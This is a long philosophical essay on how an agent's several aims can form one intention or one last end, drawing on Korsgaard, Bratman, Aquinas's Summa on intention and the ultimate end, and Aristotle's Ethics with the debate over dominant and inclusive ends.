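# How an agent can pursue several distinct aims as one coherent intention

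## What it means for several aims to be one

An agent is anything that acts for a purpose. People are the usual example, but a group that makes decisions together, such as a state or a company, can be an agent too. Most agents have several aims at once, often unrelated. A man may want to keep his job, raise a daughter and learn the piano, but in a single evening he will do some things and leave others undone. Philosophers and decision theorists (who study rational choice, often mathematically) have given several accounts of how different aims can lead to one course of action, and they disagree about what becomes one when this happens.

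Pursuing several aims together is a problem because an agent can carry out only some combinations of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an example, due to Ryan Millsap, in which Kenny has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. If he thinks only about the bread, a giant loaf will do very well, but it takes all the flour and leaves him with no cake. He could easily achieve either aim on its own, but he goes wrong if he chooses the means to one without considering the other. He therefore has to judge whole combinations of loaf and cake that he can make with the flour he has.

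The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that a person is one agent at any given moment because a person must act and has "only one body with which to act". Her example is people whose corpus callosum, the network of nerves between the two halves of the brain, has been severed. In some experiments, the halves work separately and appear unaware of each other. Korsgaard imagines that they disagree about what to do and that each sends its own orders to the limbs. The two sides of the body would then try to do different things, and neither half of the brain would get anything done. In daily life, she notes, these people seem as unified as anyone else because the halves find other ways to communicate. When one half turns the neck to look at something, for example, the other feels the tug and looks too.

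Deliberation adds something to this physical necessity. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes practical reason as the capacity to resolve, by reflection, the question of what one is to do. Someone working on that question thinks of herself as the one who chooses among her desires, and she looks for reasons to act on one or another of them. She may count a desire's strength as a reason, but on Korsgaard's view that is different from the strongest desire simply determining what she does. Most of what people care about, such as a career or a friendship, also takes time, so a person who wants it must think of her later self as the agent who will carry on with it.

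Korsgaard compares a person to a state. People with a shared territory and history make up a nation, and they become a state when they adopt a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions. But citizens who have a parliament still want different things. Similarly, the need to act shows that an agent must have some way of settling conflicts among her aims, but it leaves open whether the aims themselves ever combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* uses the same comparison to raise a doubt. Markets coordinate people who compete with one another, and nobody can attribute the outcome to the state. If a person could run her affairs in a similar way, practical necessity would demand less unity than Korsgaard supposes. The comparison is limited, though, because a person has only one body with which to act on all her desires, whereas traders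 can act separately.

When an agent with several aims acts, "one" could describe the action, the intention or plan behind it, or an overall objective that the agent uses to rank all the options. These are different, and each needs some vocabulary.

### Ends, means and the single action

An end, or aim, is what an agent is trying to do or bring about. A means is what the agent does for the sake of an end. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and therefore stops buying cigarettes. Giving up smoking is the end, and no longer buying cigarettes is a means to it.

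Some means cause their ends, as flicking a switch causes a light to come on. Other means are parts of their ends. A pianist who plays one measure of a sonata, for example, is already playing the sonata. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds cases such as registering for a conference in order to attend it, or getting a vaccination so that illness does not interrupt the school year. These means help bring about their ends without being part of them, and grouping them with causes does little harm. Something can also be both an end and a means, as when someone plays the sonata for its own sake and to entertain a guest.

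An agent can foresee a result without aiming at it. A dentist may know that pulling a tooth will hurt, but she does not pull it in order to hurt the patient, and she would be glad if it were painless. So we cannot count an agent's aims by counting the good results of the action.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Candace Vogler explains what makes a stretch of behaviour a single action by looking to the point at which the action ends. For example, a cook making a salad chops hazelnuts, slices persimmons, adds watercress and tosses everything with the dressing. If someone asks "Why are you chopping the nuts?", the cook can answer "I'm making a salad", and the same answer explains every other step. The steps belong to one action because each is on the way to the finished salad. If the cook keeps chopping nuts after the salad is ready, the chopping is no longer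 part of that action, even if the movements look similar.

### Intention and desire

An intention is a commitment to doing something, and it guides both what the agent does and what else she plans. She can desire something without committing to anything. *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001) begins with a couple, Brian and Lisa. Brian talks to his friends about marriage, writes about it in his diary, and looks happy whenever the subject comes up. Lisa wonders whether he only wants to propose or has decided to.

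Ordinary speakers observe this difference fairly reliably. Malle and Knobe asked 206 students to supply the missing verb in a sentence about a man called Carl and a large donation to charity. When the context made the donation the outcome of Carl's reasoning, 97% of the students chose "intend", "plan" or "decide". When the context suggested that Carl was still thinking it over and knew little about charities, only 43% chose one of those verbs, and most of the others chose "want". Desires and intentions also differ in what they can be about. A person can want a lot of money, or want her team to win, but she can only intend to do something herself, such as work overtime or turn up and cheer. These findings concern how people classify states of mind, and Malle and Knobe deliberately leave aside what desires and intentions really are.

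Philosophers who do take up that question often distinguish desire from intention in a similar way. Suppose a woman wants to climb a mountain on Saturday. As Malle and Knobe describe the case, she still has to ask whether she is able to do it and whether there is something she would rather do. Until she settles this, she has a desire, perhaps a very strong one, but no intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Michael Bratman holds that even an agent's predominant desire falls short of an intention. An agent who intends something tends to keep to it without reconsidering, and reasons from it when working out the next step. Once the climber has decided to go, for example, she no longer debates whether to go and turns to practical matters such as which boots to wear.

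In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) treats an intention for the future as typically part of a larger plan that a person uses to coordinate her activities over time and with other people's. He points out that someone can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that there isn't time for both, but that intending both would be irrational.

A person can intend to do something without having begun to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reviewer who intends to write about a book but has yet to open it. Some followers of Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* shaped the modern debate, reply that the reviewer is already, in a very thin sense, on the way to writing the review. Most philosophers of action since the late 1970s have accepted that intending is a state of mind distinct from acting, and the example is a good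 reason to agree with them, because it would be odd to say that the reviewer is writing anything.

### Preference and the overall objective

Unlike a desire, which is for one thing, a preference compares two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher for herself, without claiming that it is better for everyone, and she might dislike both. If she ranks them equally, she is indifferent between them.

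Preferences are complete when, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Decision theorists often assume completeness, but people routinely make choices without it. In the encyclopedia's example, a person has to choose one of five objects and knows that she likes the first better than any of the others. She can take it without working out how the other four compare.

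A utility function *u* represents an agent's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome. The number *u*(tea) is greater than *u*(coffee) exactly when the agent prefers tea to coffee, and the two are equal exactly when she is indifferent. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0, because so far only the order matters. An agent who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no utility function, because *u*(tea) would have to be greater than itself. An agent with gaps in her preferences also has no utility function in this sense. Two numbers are always either equal or one is greater, so assigning a number to every option would imply comparisons that she does not make.

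The word "utility" is a little misleading here, because economists once used it for a quantity of pleasure and thought people preferred whatever gave them more of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, twentieth-century theorists instead took preferences as basic and constructed the numbers to fit them. The tea drinker therefore has a utility function for drinks even if she has never thought about pleasure or tried to maximise anything. An overall objective, in the sense that matters for several aims, is a single standard that ranks every option open to the agent. Some agents pursue such a standard knowingly, while for others an observer can say only that their preferences are as if they did.

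### Having one kind of unity without the others

A woman who waves back at a neighbour performs one action, but she did not plan it, and it is no evidence that she ranks everything in her life by one standard. Another woman cycles to work to keep fit and to save the fare, so her ride is a single action with two ends. If her employer offered her a free train pass, she might not know whether she would keep cycling. Cycling happened to serve both ends, so she has never had to compare fitness with money.

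A single plan can include many actions. A traveller with a fortnight in Portugal may have one itinerary that includes museums, the beach and a visit to his aunt. It involves dozens of actions, most of which lie in the future. He can make the itinerary fit together, with no two things booked for the same afternoon, without ever deciding how many hours at the beach a visit to his aunt is worth.

Suppose a man cares only about how much money he will have when he retires. He ranks every job, house and investment by that sum, so he has one overall objective if anyone does. But he has only just started to think about it. He has no plan yet and has taken no action, not having chosen an investment or even made an appointment with a bank.

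An agent can have one of the three without the others, so an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the rest. For example, even if an agent must end up doing one thing, it does not follow that a single standard selected it. A person with a perfectly clear standard may also fail to make up her mind.

### Mara's Saturday

Mara has three aims for Saturday: to exercise, to spend time with her father, and to raise money for a hospice. She could go on a sponsored walk with her father, run a sponsored race alone, or have lunch with him, but she can do only one of these. The table shows how well each option would achieve each aim, on a scale from 0 to 10.

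| Option | Exercise | Time with her father | Money for the hospice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored walk with her father | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Sponsored race alone | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Lunch with her father | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The scores compare the options on one aim at a time. The race gives Mara more exercise than the walk, and lunch gives her more of her father's company than either. The table doesn't specify how a point of exercise compares with a point of money for the hospice, so anyone who wanted a single total would first have to decide how much each aim should count.

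The race is best for exercise and money, and lunch is best for time with Mara's father. The walk is second-best for each aim, but it is the only option that serves all three. An onlooker who saw Mara and her father set off on the walk could not tell whether she has one intention or three, or whether she judges exercise, company and money by any common standard.

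## Aquinas on intending two things at once

If Mara chooses the sponsored walk for the exercise, for her father's company and for the hospice, she seems to intend three things at once. In *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas considers and rejects three arguments that nobody can intend even two. In rejecting them, he describes several ways of aiming at more than one thing and explains how things that are separate in the world can become a single object of intention.

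The *Summa* is a long series of questions, with several articles to each. An article usually begins with objections to the view that Aquinas will defend and cites an authority on the other side. He then gives his own answer and replies to the objections. Question 12 of the First Part of the Second Part is about intention, and its third article has the title *Whether one can intend two things at the same time?*

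### What Aquinas means by intention

For Aquinas, to intend something is to tend towards it, which is an act of the will. He distinguishes three attitudes a person can take to health. She can simply want it, enjoy it once she has it, or intend it, which means she wants to reach it by means of something else. In his vocabulary, someone who takes medicine to get well intends health and chooses the medicine, whereas philosophers today would say that she intends both. He does allow that a person can intend an end before she has settled on any means to it.

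For Aquinas, reason orders means and ends, and the will tends toward the end. Both are powers of the same person. A sick person works out that a medicine leads to health, and then pursues health by taking it. She therefore intends health as she has already thought of it, as something the medicine leads to.

An intended end need not be a last end, meaning one that the agent wants for the sake of nothing further. A traveller who goes from A to C through B is heading for B as well as C, although she will not stop at B. Aquinas adds an argument from his belief that everyone's last end is happiness. If people intended only last ends, they would all have the same intention. Since they have different intentions, they must also intend ends along the way.

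### The three objections

The first objection relies on Augustine, who wrote that a man cannot direct his intention to God and to bodily benefits at the same time. The objector infers that no one can intend any two things at once. Aquinas replies that Augustine meant having both as last ends, and agrees that one person cannot have several last ends. On this reading, someone can still intend both if she wants the bodily benefit for the sake of God, because only God is then her last end.

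The second objection is that intention is a kind of movement, and a single movement in one direction cannot have several termini, or end points. A walker, for example, cannot head for two villages on opposite sides of a valley at once. Aquinas replies that a movement can have two termini if one lies on the way to the other, as when the walker heads for a bridge and the village beyond it. He concedes that otherwise they cannot both be termini of one movement. But he adds that a person can take as one what is many in reality, and that her intention goes towards things as she has already ordered them in thought. Most of his account of how separate aims become one depends on this last point.

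According to the third objection, a person has to understand what she intends, and Aristotle held that nobody can understand several things at once. Aquinas answers that people can do so insofar as those things are in some way one.

Against the objectors, Aquinas argues from nature. The tongue serves both taste and speech, and art imitates nature, so a person can also direct one thing to two ends. This is weak as an argument about intention, because a tongue has two functions without intending either. Aquinas himself says two articles later that things without reason tend to their ends only as an arrow does when an archer has aimed it. The example is still useful because, unlike the comparison with a walker, it shows one thing serving two ends when neither is a means to the other. People do not taste in order to speak or speak in order to taste.

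### Four ways to aim at two things

The simplest way to intend two things at once is to pursue one for the sake of the other. An apothecary who mixes a medicine to make someone healthy intends the mixing and the health together. The bridge and the village are related in the same way.

In other cases a person chooses one thing because it serves several purposes, and the purposes are not for the sake of each other. Aquinas argues that people prefer one thing to another because it is better, and that one way a thing can be better is by being useful for more purposes. He concludes that someone who chooses a thing for this reason evidently intends several things.

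Two things can also make up one whole. Aquinas's example is health, which depends on the right amounts of both heat and cold. Medieval physicians thought of health partly as a balance of hot and cold in the body, so a doctor who warmed a patient in one respect and cooled him in another was pursuing a single result that neither treatment could achieve alone.

Finally, a person can intend two things that fall under something common to both. Acquiring wine and acquiring clothing both come under wealth, and Aquinas holds that someone who intends wealth can intend both. His Latin word is *lucrum*, which is closer to "gain" and suits the example well, since a trader seeking gain may buy wine and cloth without having any use for either.

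The last two ways differ when the agent achieves only one of the two aims. A doctor who can supply the heat but not the cold has failed to produce health, whereas a trader who gets the wine but not the cloth has still made a gain, though a smaller one. In question 85 of the First Part, *The Mode and Order of Intellective Understanding*, Aquinas draws a similar distinction between two sorts of whole. Gain resembles a universal whole such as "animal", which contains man and lion as possibilities. Health resembles an integral whole, which contains its parts outright, as a house contains its stones.

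### How a person takes many things as one

In the fourth article of question 12, Aquinas asks whether intending an end and willing the means to it are one act or two. If someone considers the medicine and her health separately and wants each, there are two acts of will. But if she wants the medicine for the sake of her health, there is only one, Aquinas argues, because the end is her reason for willing the means, and an object and the reason for it come under the same act. He compares this to sight, in which one act takes in both a colour and the light that makes it visible, and to inference. A person can think about a principle and a conclusion one after the other, but when she accepts the conclusion because of the principle, she does so in one act.

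This explains the unity of the apothecary's two aims, but not that of exercise and a hospice, where neither aim is the reason for the other. For cases like that, Aquinas refers back to what he has written about understanding, including the article *Whether we can understand many things at the same time?* He answers there that the intellect can understand many things as one, but not as many. A person understands through forms, which are roughly like concepts, and she can grasp at once whatever she can grasp through a single form. When she needs several forms, she has to grasp the things one after another. He compares this to how one body cannot have two different shapes at the same time.

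Someone who thinks of a house, for example, thinks of its walls and roof together through the one form of the house, but indistinctly. To consider the roof as a roof and then the walls as walls, she needs separate acts. Dubouclez (2014), in *Plura simul intelligere*, a history of the medieval and Renaissance debate on this subject, finds Aquinas's fullest statement in another work, the seventh *Quodlibet*. There Aquinas says that a person understands one thing "first" and others as a consequence. She can understand a line first and its parts along with it, but she can never understand several things first.

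If intending works like understanding in this respect, uniting aims under one heading has a drawback. The trader who intends gain intends the wine only as one more gain and need not think about how it tastes. That is harmless in trade, but Mara wants her father's company as more than one of the good things a Saturday can contain. The more she thinks of it as time with him in particular, the less a general heading captures what she wants. Aquinas does not say whether the indistinctness carries over from the intellect to the will, but if it does, a common heading suits people who care mainly about the general aim it names.

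Many of Aquinas's successors thought he had been too strict about the intellect. According to Dubouclez, thinkers from John of Jandun (died 1328) to Franciscus Lychetus (died 1520) argued that a human mind can perform several acts of understanding at once, and by the first half of the seventeenth century this had become an accepted position. Thomas Wylton, for example, held that a person must grasp each element of what she knows individually, not just as an implicit part of a whole. By the end of the sixteenth century, the usual explanation was that the mind can divide its attention. Francisco Suárez worked out in detail how it might do so, though ostensibly he was discussing only angels.

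If these critics are right, the third objection fails for a simpler reason than the one Aquinas gave. Mara could think of exercise and of the hospice in two simultaneous thoughts, and neither would have to be part of the other. But the second objection would still stand. It concerns how one movement of the will can have two termini, and simultaneous thoughts might produce only simultaneous intentions. So Aquinas would still need to explain how separate things become one aim.

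### Whether a common description comes too cheaply

Any two aims have something in common. Learning Greek and painting a fence both take patience, and a person might do either in May. If a shared description were enough to make two aims one, every pair of aims would be one, and it would be pointless to ask whether someone's aims were united.

We can understand two things together just by comparing them. *Whether we can understand many things at the same time?* says that a person who knows the difference between two things knows both in knowing that difference. Berquist, in *Intention, Choice, and the Acts of Will*, a lecture on question 12, gives the example of thinking that a dog is not a cat. Nobody can understand what a dog is and what a cat is in one act, he says, but someone who thinks that one is not the other understands them together. The same could be done with any two things, including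 Greek and a fence.

But nobody can pursue the difference between Greek and a fence. In the article, Aquinas requires that the two things fall under something common *quod potest esse intentum*, "which can be intended". The common element must therefore be a possible aim, and being able to think of the two things together is not enough.

Aquinas does not say what makes something a possible aim. Brock (2019) offers an answer in *The Specification of Action in St. Thomas* while examining how much of an action falls within the agent's intention. On his reading, a person can intend a thing only if she judges it good because of some feature and believes that she can attain it by acting. This rules out most trivial descriptions of an aim, such as "doing things that take patience", since few people see anything good in doing things simply because they take patience.

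Whether a shared description unites two aims in one intention depends more on the agent than on the words. A child on a scavenger hunt may want to collect as many things that begin with W as she can, so for her a walnut and a whistle come under one intention. For a shopper, the same aim would be absurd. An observer who notices that two of someone's aims share a description therefore learns very little until he knows whether the description matters to her.

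Aquinas starts with someone who already intends wealth and adds that this person can intend wine and clothing in doing so, rather than starting with two purchases and looking for a word that covers both. Suppose a woman buys wine for a dinner party and a coat for the winter. Both are acquisitions, but she would not accept a second coat in place of the wine, which is good evidence that she has two aims. The trader would take barley instead of wine if it sold for more, because his aim is gain.

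The very general description "happiness" passes all these tests, since people see something good in whatever they aim at, and happiness is something they can want and take steps towards. Aquinas holds that everyone has happiness as a last end, so he can hardly deny that it unites any two aims of one person. The worry that aims are too easily unified is justified at this level. But he also insists that people have different intentions short of happiness, so he needs a narrower description to decide whether Mara's plans for Saturday amount to one intention or three.

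If a narrower heading does unite two aims, we can still ask whether the trader intends only gain or also something more specific. Modern readers of Aquinas disagree about a similar question. Brock contrasts his view with that of the New Natural Law theorists John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle, who hold that an agent intends what she does only under the description that makes it attractive to her. Brock thinks she intends the whole concrete thing, with every feature she believes it to have.

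Brock illustrates this with Aquinas's example of a sawmaker, who uses iron because it is hard but also knows that it is apt to rust. On Brock's reading, the sawmaker intends to make an iron saw, and so a saw that is apt to rust, although the rust is no part of his reason. Similarly, a thief who steals a consecrated gold cup may care only about the gold, but Aquinas counts the theft as sacrilege because the thief would rather take a sacred object than go without the gold. This second case is strong evidence for Brock's reading, because the cup's consecration determines what kind of act the theft is, even though the thief is indifferent to it.

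The trader therefore intends to buy wine and to buy cloth, and the common heading of gain explains why he intends both without replacing either intention. Porter (2015), in *Choice, Causality, and Relation*, reaches a compatible conclusion about moral judgment. She argues that, for Aquinas, an agent's good overall aims are not enough to describe or evaluate a particular action, because what the agent immediately chooses is always morally relevant and can be decisive. Someone who defrauds a neighbour to support a hospice has still chosen fraud, even if she sincerely thinks of everything she does as helping the sick. Both sides of the dispute agree that an agent can intend something under a description only if that description attracts her, which is enough to exclude shared descriptions that an onlooker could invent.

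### One intention or several

Aquinas concludes that someone who prefers a thing because it serves more purposes intends several things. Mara's table shows why this is plausible. The walk is not her best option for any single aim, nor for exercise and money together, since the race is better for both. If she chooses the walk for what it contributes to these aims, she must be giving weight to her father's company and to at least one of the other two.

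The argument works only if the chooser already has the purposes in question, as Mara does. A camper may buy a penknife with no particular task in mind, preferring it for the number of purposes it could serve. She doesn't intend to open a tin or cut a rope; at most she intends to be prepared.

Even then, someone who intends several things does not necessarily have several intentions. The apothecary intends two things in one movement of the will. It is less clear whether someone with unrelated purposes does the same. In the main answer, Aquinas says that a person can intend two unrelated things at the same time. In the reply to the second objection, he denies that two unrelated termini can belong to one movement unless the person takes them as one. The two passages are consistent if serving several purposes is enough for intending several things, but intending them in one movement also requires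 a whole or a common aim.

Aquinas's explanation of means and ends supports this reading. Wanting medicine for the sake of health is one act of will because health is the reason for wanting the medicine. The woman who cycles to work has two such reasons, fitness and saving the fare, and either could be enough without the other. By Aquinas's own standard, she seems to have two movements of the will that happen to result in the same bicycle ride.

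Commentators divide the cases differently. Berquist lists three ways in which many aims become one: order, a whole and a common aspect. He leaves out the case of one thing serving several purposes, as one would expect if that does not unite them. A digest of question 12 from the Catholic Treasury Network says that an intention may be singular or plural, and that a plural one has several compatible aims. In its example, a man who gives alms to relieve the poor, practise self-denial, do penance and please God has several intentions. But he might also practise self-denial as a penance and do penance in order to please God. Those three aims would then form a series, which on Aquinas's account needs only one movement, so having several aims does not always mean having several intentions.

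Aquinas comes closest to counting in an earlier article, *Whether human acts are specified by their end?*, where he says that one act has only one proximate end but can have several remote ends if one of them is the end of another. His example is killing a man, which a person might do to safeguard justice or to satisfy his anger. Physically these are the same kind of act, but morally there are several acts, one of virtue and another of vice. If he is imagining an executioner who kills from both motives at once, then the two ends remain distinct even though there is only one killing. However, the passage may only mean that two killings of the same physical kind can differ morally, in which case it doesn't address mixed motives. The wording allows either reading, so it would be rash to rely on it heavily.

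In a passage that Dubouclez quotes from the *Disputed Questions on Truth*, Aquinas compares the intellect to a fire that heats several bodies around it at once. He writes that there are many intentions on the side of the things to which the intellect is directed, but one from the unity of the intellect and its form. He is discussing understanding there, and by "intention" he means the mind's being directed at something. Still, the passage suggests that he would have seen no contradiction in saying that an agent has several intentions, counted by the things aimed at, and also one, counted by the idea that holds them together, if there is such an idea.

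Whether Mara has a single intention depends on how she thinks of the walk, and the clearest evidence would be what she does if part of it falls through. Suppose her father cancels on Saturday morning. If she wanted an outing in which the exercise, the company and the fundraising belonged together, the outing is off and she has to decide again what to do with the day. But if she goes to run the race instead, exercise and money for the hospice were probably separate aims from the start, and the walk was just the best way to pursue them while her father was free.

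## One last end for all of an agent's aims

Even if Mara wants the exercise and the money for the hospice separately, she may want both for the sake of something further, such as living well. Aristotle and Aquinas both thought that a person's aims could lead to one last end in this way. On their view, the life her aims belong to unites them, whether or not she thinks of Saturday as a single outing. They held that every aim leads eventually to something the agent wants for itself, and that all her aims lead to the same thing. Someone could accept the first claim without the second.

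### Aristotle's hierarchy of arts

Aristotle begins *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* by observing that different activities have different aims. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship, and strategy at victory. Some activities serve others. A bridle-maker works for riders, and cavalrymen ride for a general who wants to win a war. Aristotle holds that victory is more worth having than a bridle because the bridle-maker's work is for the sake of the general's.

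Aristotle puts politics at the top of this hierarchy. Statesmen decide which sciences a city should study and who should learn them, and they make use of strategy, economics and rhetoric. He concludes that the end of politics must include the ends of the other arts and must be the good for human beings. He thinks a single person and a city have the same end, though achieving it for a city is finer.

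Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, points out that real activities are less tidy than this. People ride for pleasure as well as in battle. Two arts can also serve each other, since riders use bridles and a bridle-maker may ride to work. The hierarchy is a good model of how one end can organise many activities, but the examples don't show that every activity falls under the same end.

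### Whether all chains of ends stop in the same place

Aristotle also argues, more abstractly, that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". Suppose Mara wanted each thing only as a means to another. Then nothing she achieved would be what she was after. So she must pursue at least some of her aims for their own sake.

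Several philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach, have accused Aristotle of drawing a much larger conclusion from this. Every train on a railway network terminates at some station, but it doesn't follow that there is one station where they all terminate. The two claims differ in the order of "every" and "some":

- For every chain of ends, there is some end at which it stops.
- There is some end at which every chain stops.

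The move from the first claim to the second is an invalid inference that logicians call a quantifier shift. Mara's training may lead to fitness, and her calls to her father may lead to his company, without either end leading to anything further. Green reports in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* that some critics find Aristotle making this mistake in the opening sentence of the *Ethics*, and others at the start of the second chapter.

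The sentence that opens the second chapter is awkward. Aristotle writes that if we want some end for its own sake and everything else for the sake of it, and if we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, then this end must be the chief good. He puts the remark about infinity in a parenthesis. Hardie reads the sentence as conditional. On his reading, Aristotle correctly points out that if people want some things as means, they must want something for itself, and adds that if there were only one such thing, it would be useful to know what it was. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, objects that the clause about not choosing everything for the sake of something else would then serve no purpose. He thinks Aristotle must have meant it as a proof that there is a single end.

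Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, finds a use for the clause, following an earlier paper by Michael Wedin. Let *Pxy* mean that the agent pursues *x* for the sake of *y*. Aristotle's two suppositions are then:

- (A) ∃*x*∀*y* *Pyx*: there is an end for whose sake the agent pursues every end, including that end itself.
- (B) ∃*x*∀*y*(*y* ≠ *x* → ¬*Pxy*): there is an end that the agent pursues for the sake of no other end.

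Together they entail that exactly one end meets both descriptions. Suppose *a* is an end for whose sake the agent pursues everything. She then pursues every other end for the sake of *a*, so none of the others can be the end described in B. B guarantees that such an end exists, so it must be *a*. There also can't be another end *b* for whose sake she pursues everything, because she would then pursue *a* for the sake of *b*. Without B, two ends might each be for the sake of the other, and neither would count as the best good.

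This clears Aristotle of the quantifier shift but makes him assume that there is an end for which people pursue everything. Vranas notes that the hierarchy of arts, which comes just before this sentence, may be the beginning of an argument for that assumption. But a few chapters later, Aristotle allows that there may be "more than one" end of action. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, a conference abstract, treats a set of connected pursuits as a branching tree with one highest good at the top, and reads Aristotle as accepting that there may be several trees.

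Even the argument for the modest conclusion that every chain of aims stops somewhere has a gap. A woman might train to win a prize, want the prize money to buy running shoes, and want the shoes to train in. Her chain has only three aims, but it circles back without reaching an end that she pursues for nothing further. Vranas thinks Aristotle overlooked circles like this. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe reply that the runner could get everything she wants and still get nothing that she wants for its own sake. Their complaint about this runner is fair, but if she also enjoys running, her desires are not empty. So the regress argument shows that people must want some things for their own sake, but it leaves open how many.

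### Completeness and self-sufficiency

In the seventh chapter Aristotle describes what the highest good would have to be like. It must be complete, or final (the Greek word, *teleios*, can mean either), and he ranks ends by this standard. People want wealth and flutes only for what they can do with them. Honour, pleasure, reason and virtue are more final, because people would choose them even if nothing came of them, though they also choose them for the sake of happiness. Nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything else, so it is final without qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* gives three marks of the highest good: it is desirable for itself, it is not desirable for the sake of any other good, and all other goods are desirable for its sake. An end could have the first two without the third, as Mara's fitness would if she wanted it only for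 itself and wanted nothing else for its sake.

The highest good must also be self-sufficient, meaning that by itself it makes life desirable and lacking in nothing. Aristotle means sufficient for a person's parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens, not only for the person, though he says the list must stop somewhere or it would never end. He adds that nothing is more desirable than happiness, and that happiness is not to be counted as one good among others. If it were, happiness plus some trivial good would be better than happiness alone.

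Most proposals for a single end fail this test quickly. A rich man with no friends would be better off with a friend, so wealth lacks something. It is harder to see how anything could pass. The Greek word for happiness is *eudaimonia*, and Ackrill suggests that it means something more like "the best possible life" than a feeling of contentment. He writes that it is "doing well", not the result of doing well. This meaning would explain why nobody wants *eudaimonia* for the sake of something else, and why people can agree in wanting it but disagree about everything it involves. Aristotle remarks that the same man may identify happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when poor.

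### Aquinas on willing everything for one end

Aquinas separates two claims that critics accuse Aristotle of confusing. In *Man's Ultimate End*, the first question of the First Part of the Second Part, one article is about whether there is a last end at all, and the next is about whether a person can have several.

Aquinas argues that there is a last end by distinguishing the order of intention from the order of execution. The last end comes first in intention because it gets a person to want things, so nobody would want anything without one. Execution begins with the first means, and without one nobody would ever start. Aquinas does allow an infinite series of ends that have no essential connection with each other. This concession is useful because Thomas Hobbes later denied that there was any last end and described happiness as a continual progress of desire from one object to another.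 A person could live as Hobbes describes and never run out of new things to want, provided that she wanted some of them for themselves.

*Man's Ultimate End* gives three arguments that each person has only one last end. The best starts from the idea that a person wants her last end as her complete good, with nothing outside it left to desire. If she wanted two things in this way, each would leave out the other, so neither would be complete. This argument is convincing, but it still allows a person with one last end to want several different things for their own sake. Augustine had reported that some thinkers put the last end in four things: pleasure, tranquillity, the primary goods of nature, and virtue. Aquinas replies that they treated the four as parts of one complete good.

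Aquinas also argues that willing starts from what people desire by nature, just as reasoning starts from what they know by nature, and that nature tends to only one thing. But reasoning can start from several principles, as a proof in geometry does, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that willing starts from only one. Finally, he argues that everything people can will belongs to one genus, and that a genus has a single first principle. At most, this shows that everything a person wants seems good to her, a shared description so general that it would unite any two of her aims.

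He then argues that a person wills everything she wills for the sake of her last end. Whatever she wants, she wants as something good. If it isn't her complete good, she must want it as tending towards that good, because the beginning of a thing is for the sake of its completion. He also compares the last end to the first mover in a series, without which nothing later would move.

Aquinas considers some actions that don't seem to serve any larger purpose. Jokes and games have no end outside themselves, but they give a person pleasure or rest, which are part of her good. Someone who studies a science for its own sake is pursuing one of the goods that her complete good includes. He has already said that stroking one's beard absentmindedly isn't a properly human action, because it doesn't come from deliberation.

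Aquinas also considers the objection that hardly anyone thinks about her last end while buying stamps. He replies that a traveller need not think of his destination at every step, because the force of his first intention remains in everything he wants along the way. This is plausible for the traveller because he would turn back if he learned that the road led somewhere else, which shows that the intention guides him even when he isn't thinking about his destination. Similar evidence is harder to find for a whole life. If Mara learned that her fundraising did nothing for her own complete good, she might well carry on, because she wants the money to go to the hospice. Aquinas could answer that helping the hospice is itself part of her complete good. But he would then be including it because she wants it, so her wanting it could not be evidence that a prior intention guided her.

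In the next article Aquinas distinguishes the concept of a last end from the thing in which a person looks for it. Everyone wants to be fulfilled, but some look for fulfilment in riches and others in pleasure, just as everyone enjoys sweetness but some prefer wine and others honey. A person can't decide what to do just from having one last end in the first sense. She also needs to know what her fulfilment consists in, and whether it is one good or many.

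### Dominant and inclusive ends

Hardie introduced the terms "dominant end" and "inclusive end" for this distinction. A dominant end is a single good that takes priority over the others, such as political power for Disraeli or the art of the novel for Henry James. An inclusive end is a comprehensive plan for satisfying a person's most important desires together. Hardie thinks Aristotle confused the two. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle calls it a sign of great folly not to organise one's life with some end in view, such as honour, reputation, wealth or culture. Hardie answers that very few people live for one object, while many more plan their lives. A plan can give priority to some things or equal consideration to several, and a person can even plan not to plan.

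By the end of the *Ethics*, Aristotle's official view is that perfect happiness is contemplation, the activity of someone who understands the highest truths. Hardie objects that the best life cannot consist in gaining one object by giving up all the rest, which would be "too high a price" even for philosophy. He thinks Aristotle's remark that happiness is not one good among others should have led him to an inclusive end.

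Ackrill argues that Aristotle did have an inclusive end in mind, at least in the first book. In his best-known example, a man putts for the sake of playing golf, and may play golf for the sake of having a good holiday, because putting is part of the golf and the golf is part of the holiday. Similarly, people can want pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness, if a happy life is made up of such things. Happiness would then be the most final end because it includes all the other final ends. This also explains the test of self-sufficiency, since no one can improve a life by adding a good that it already contains.

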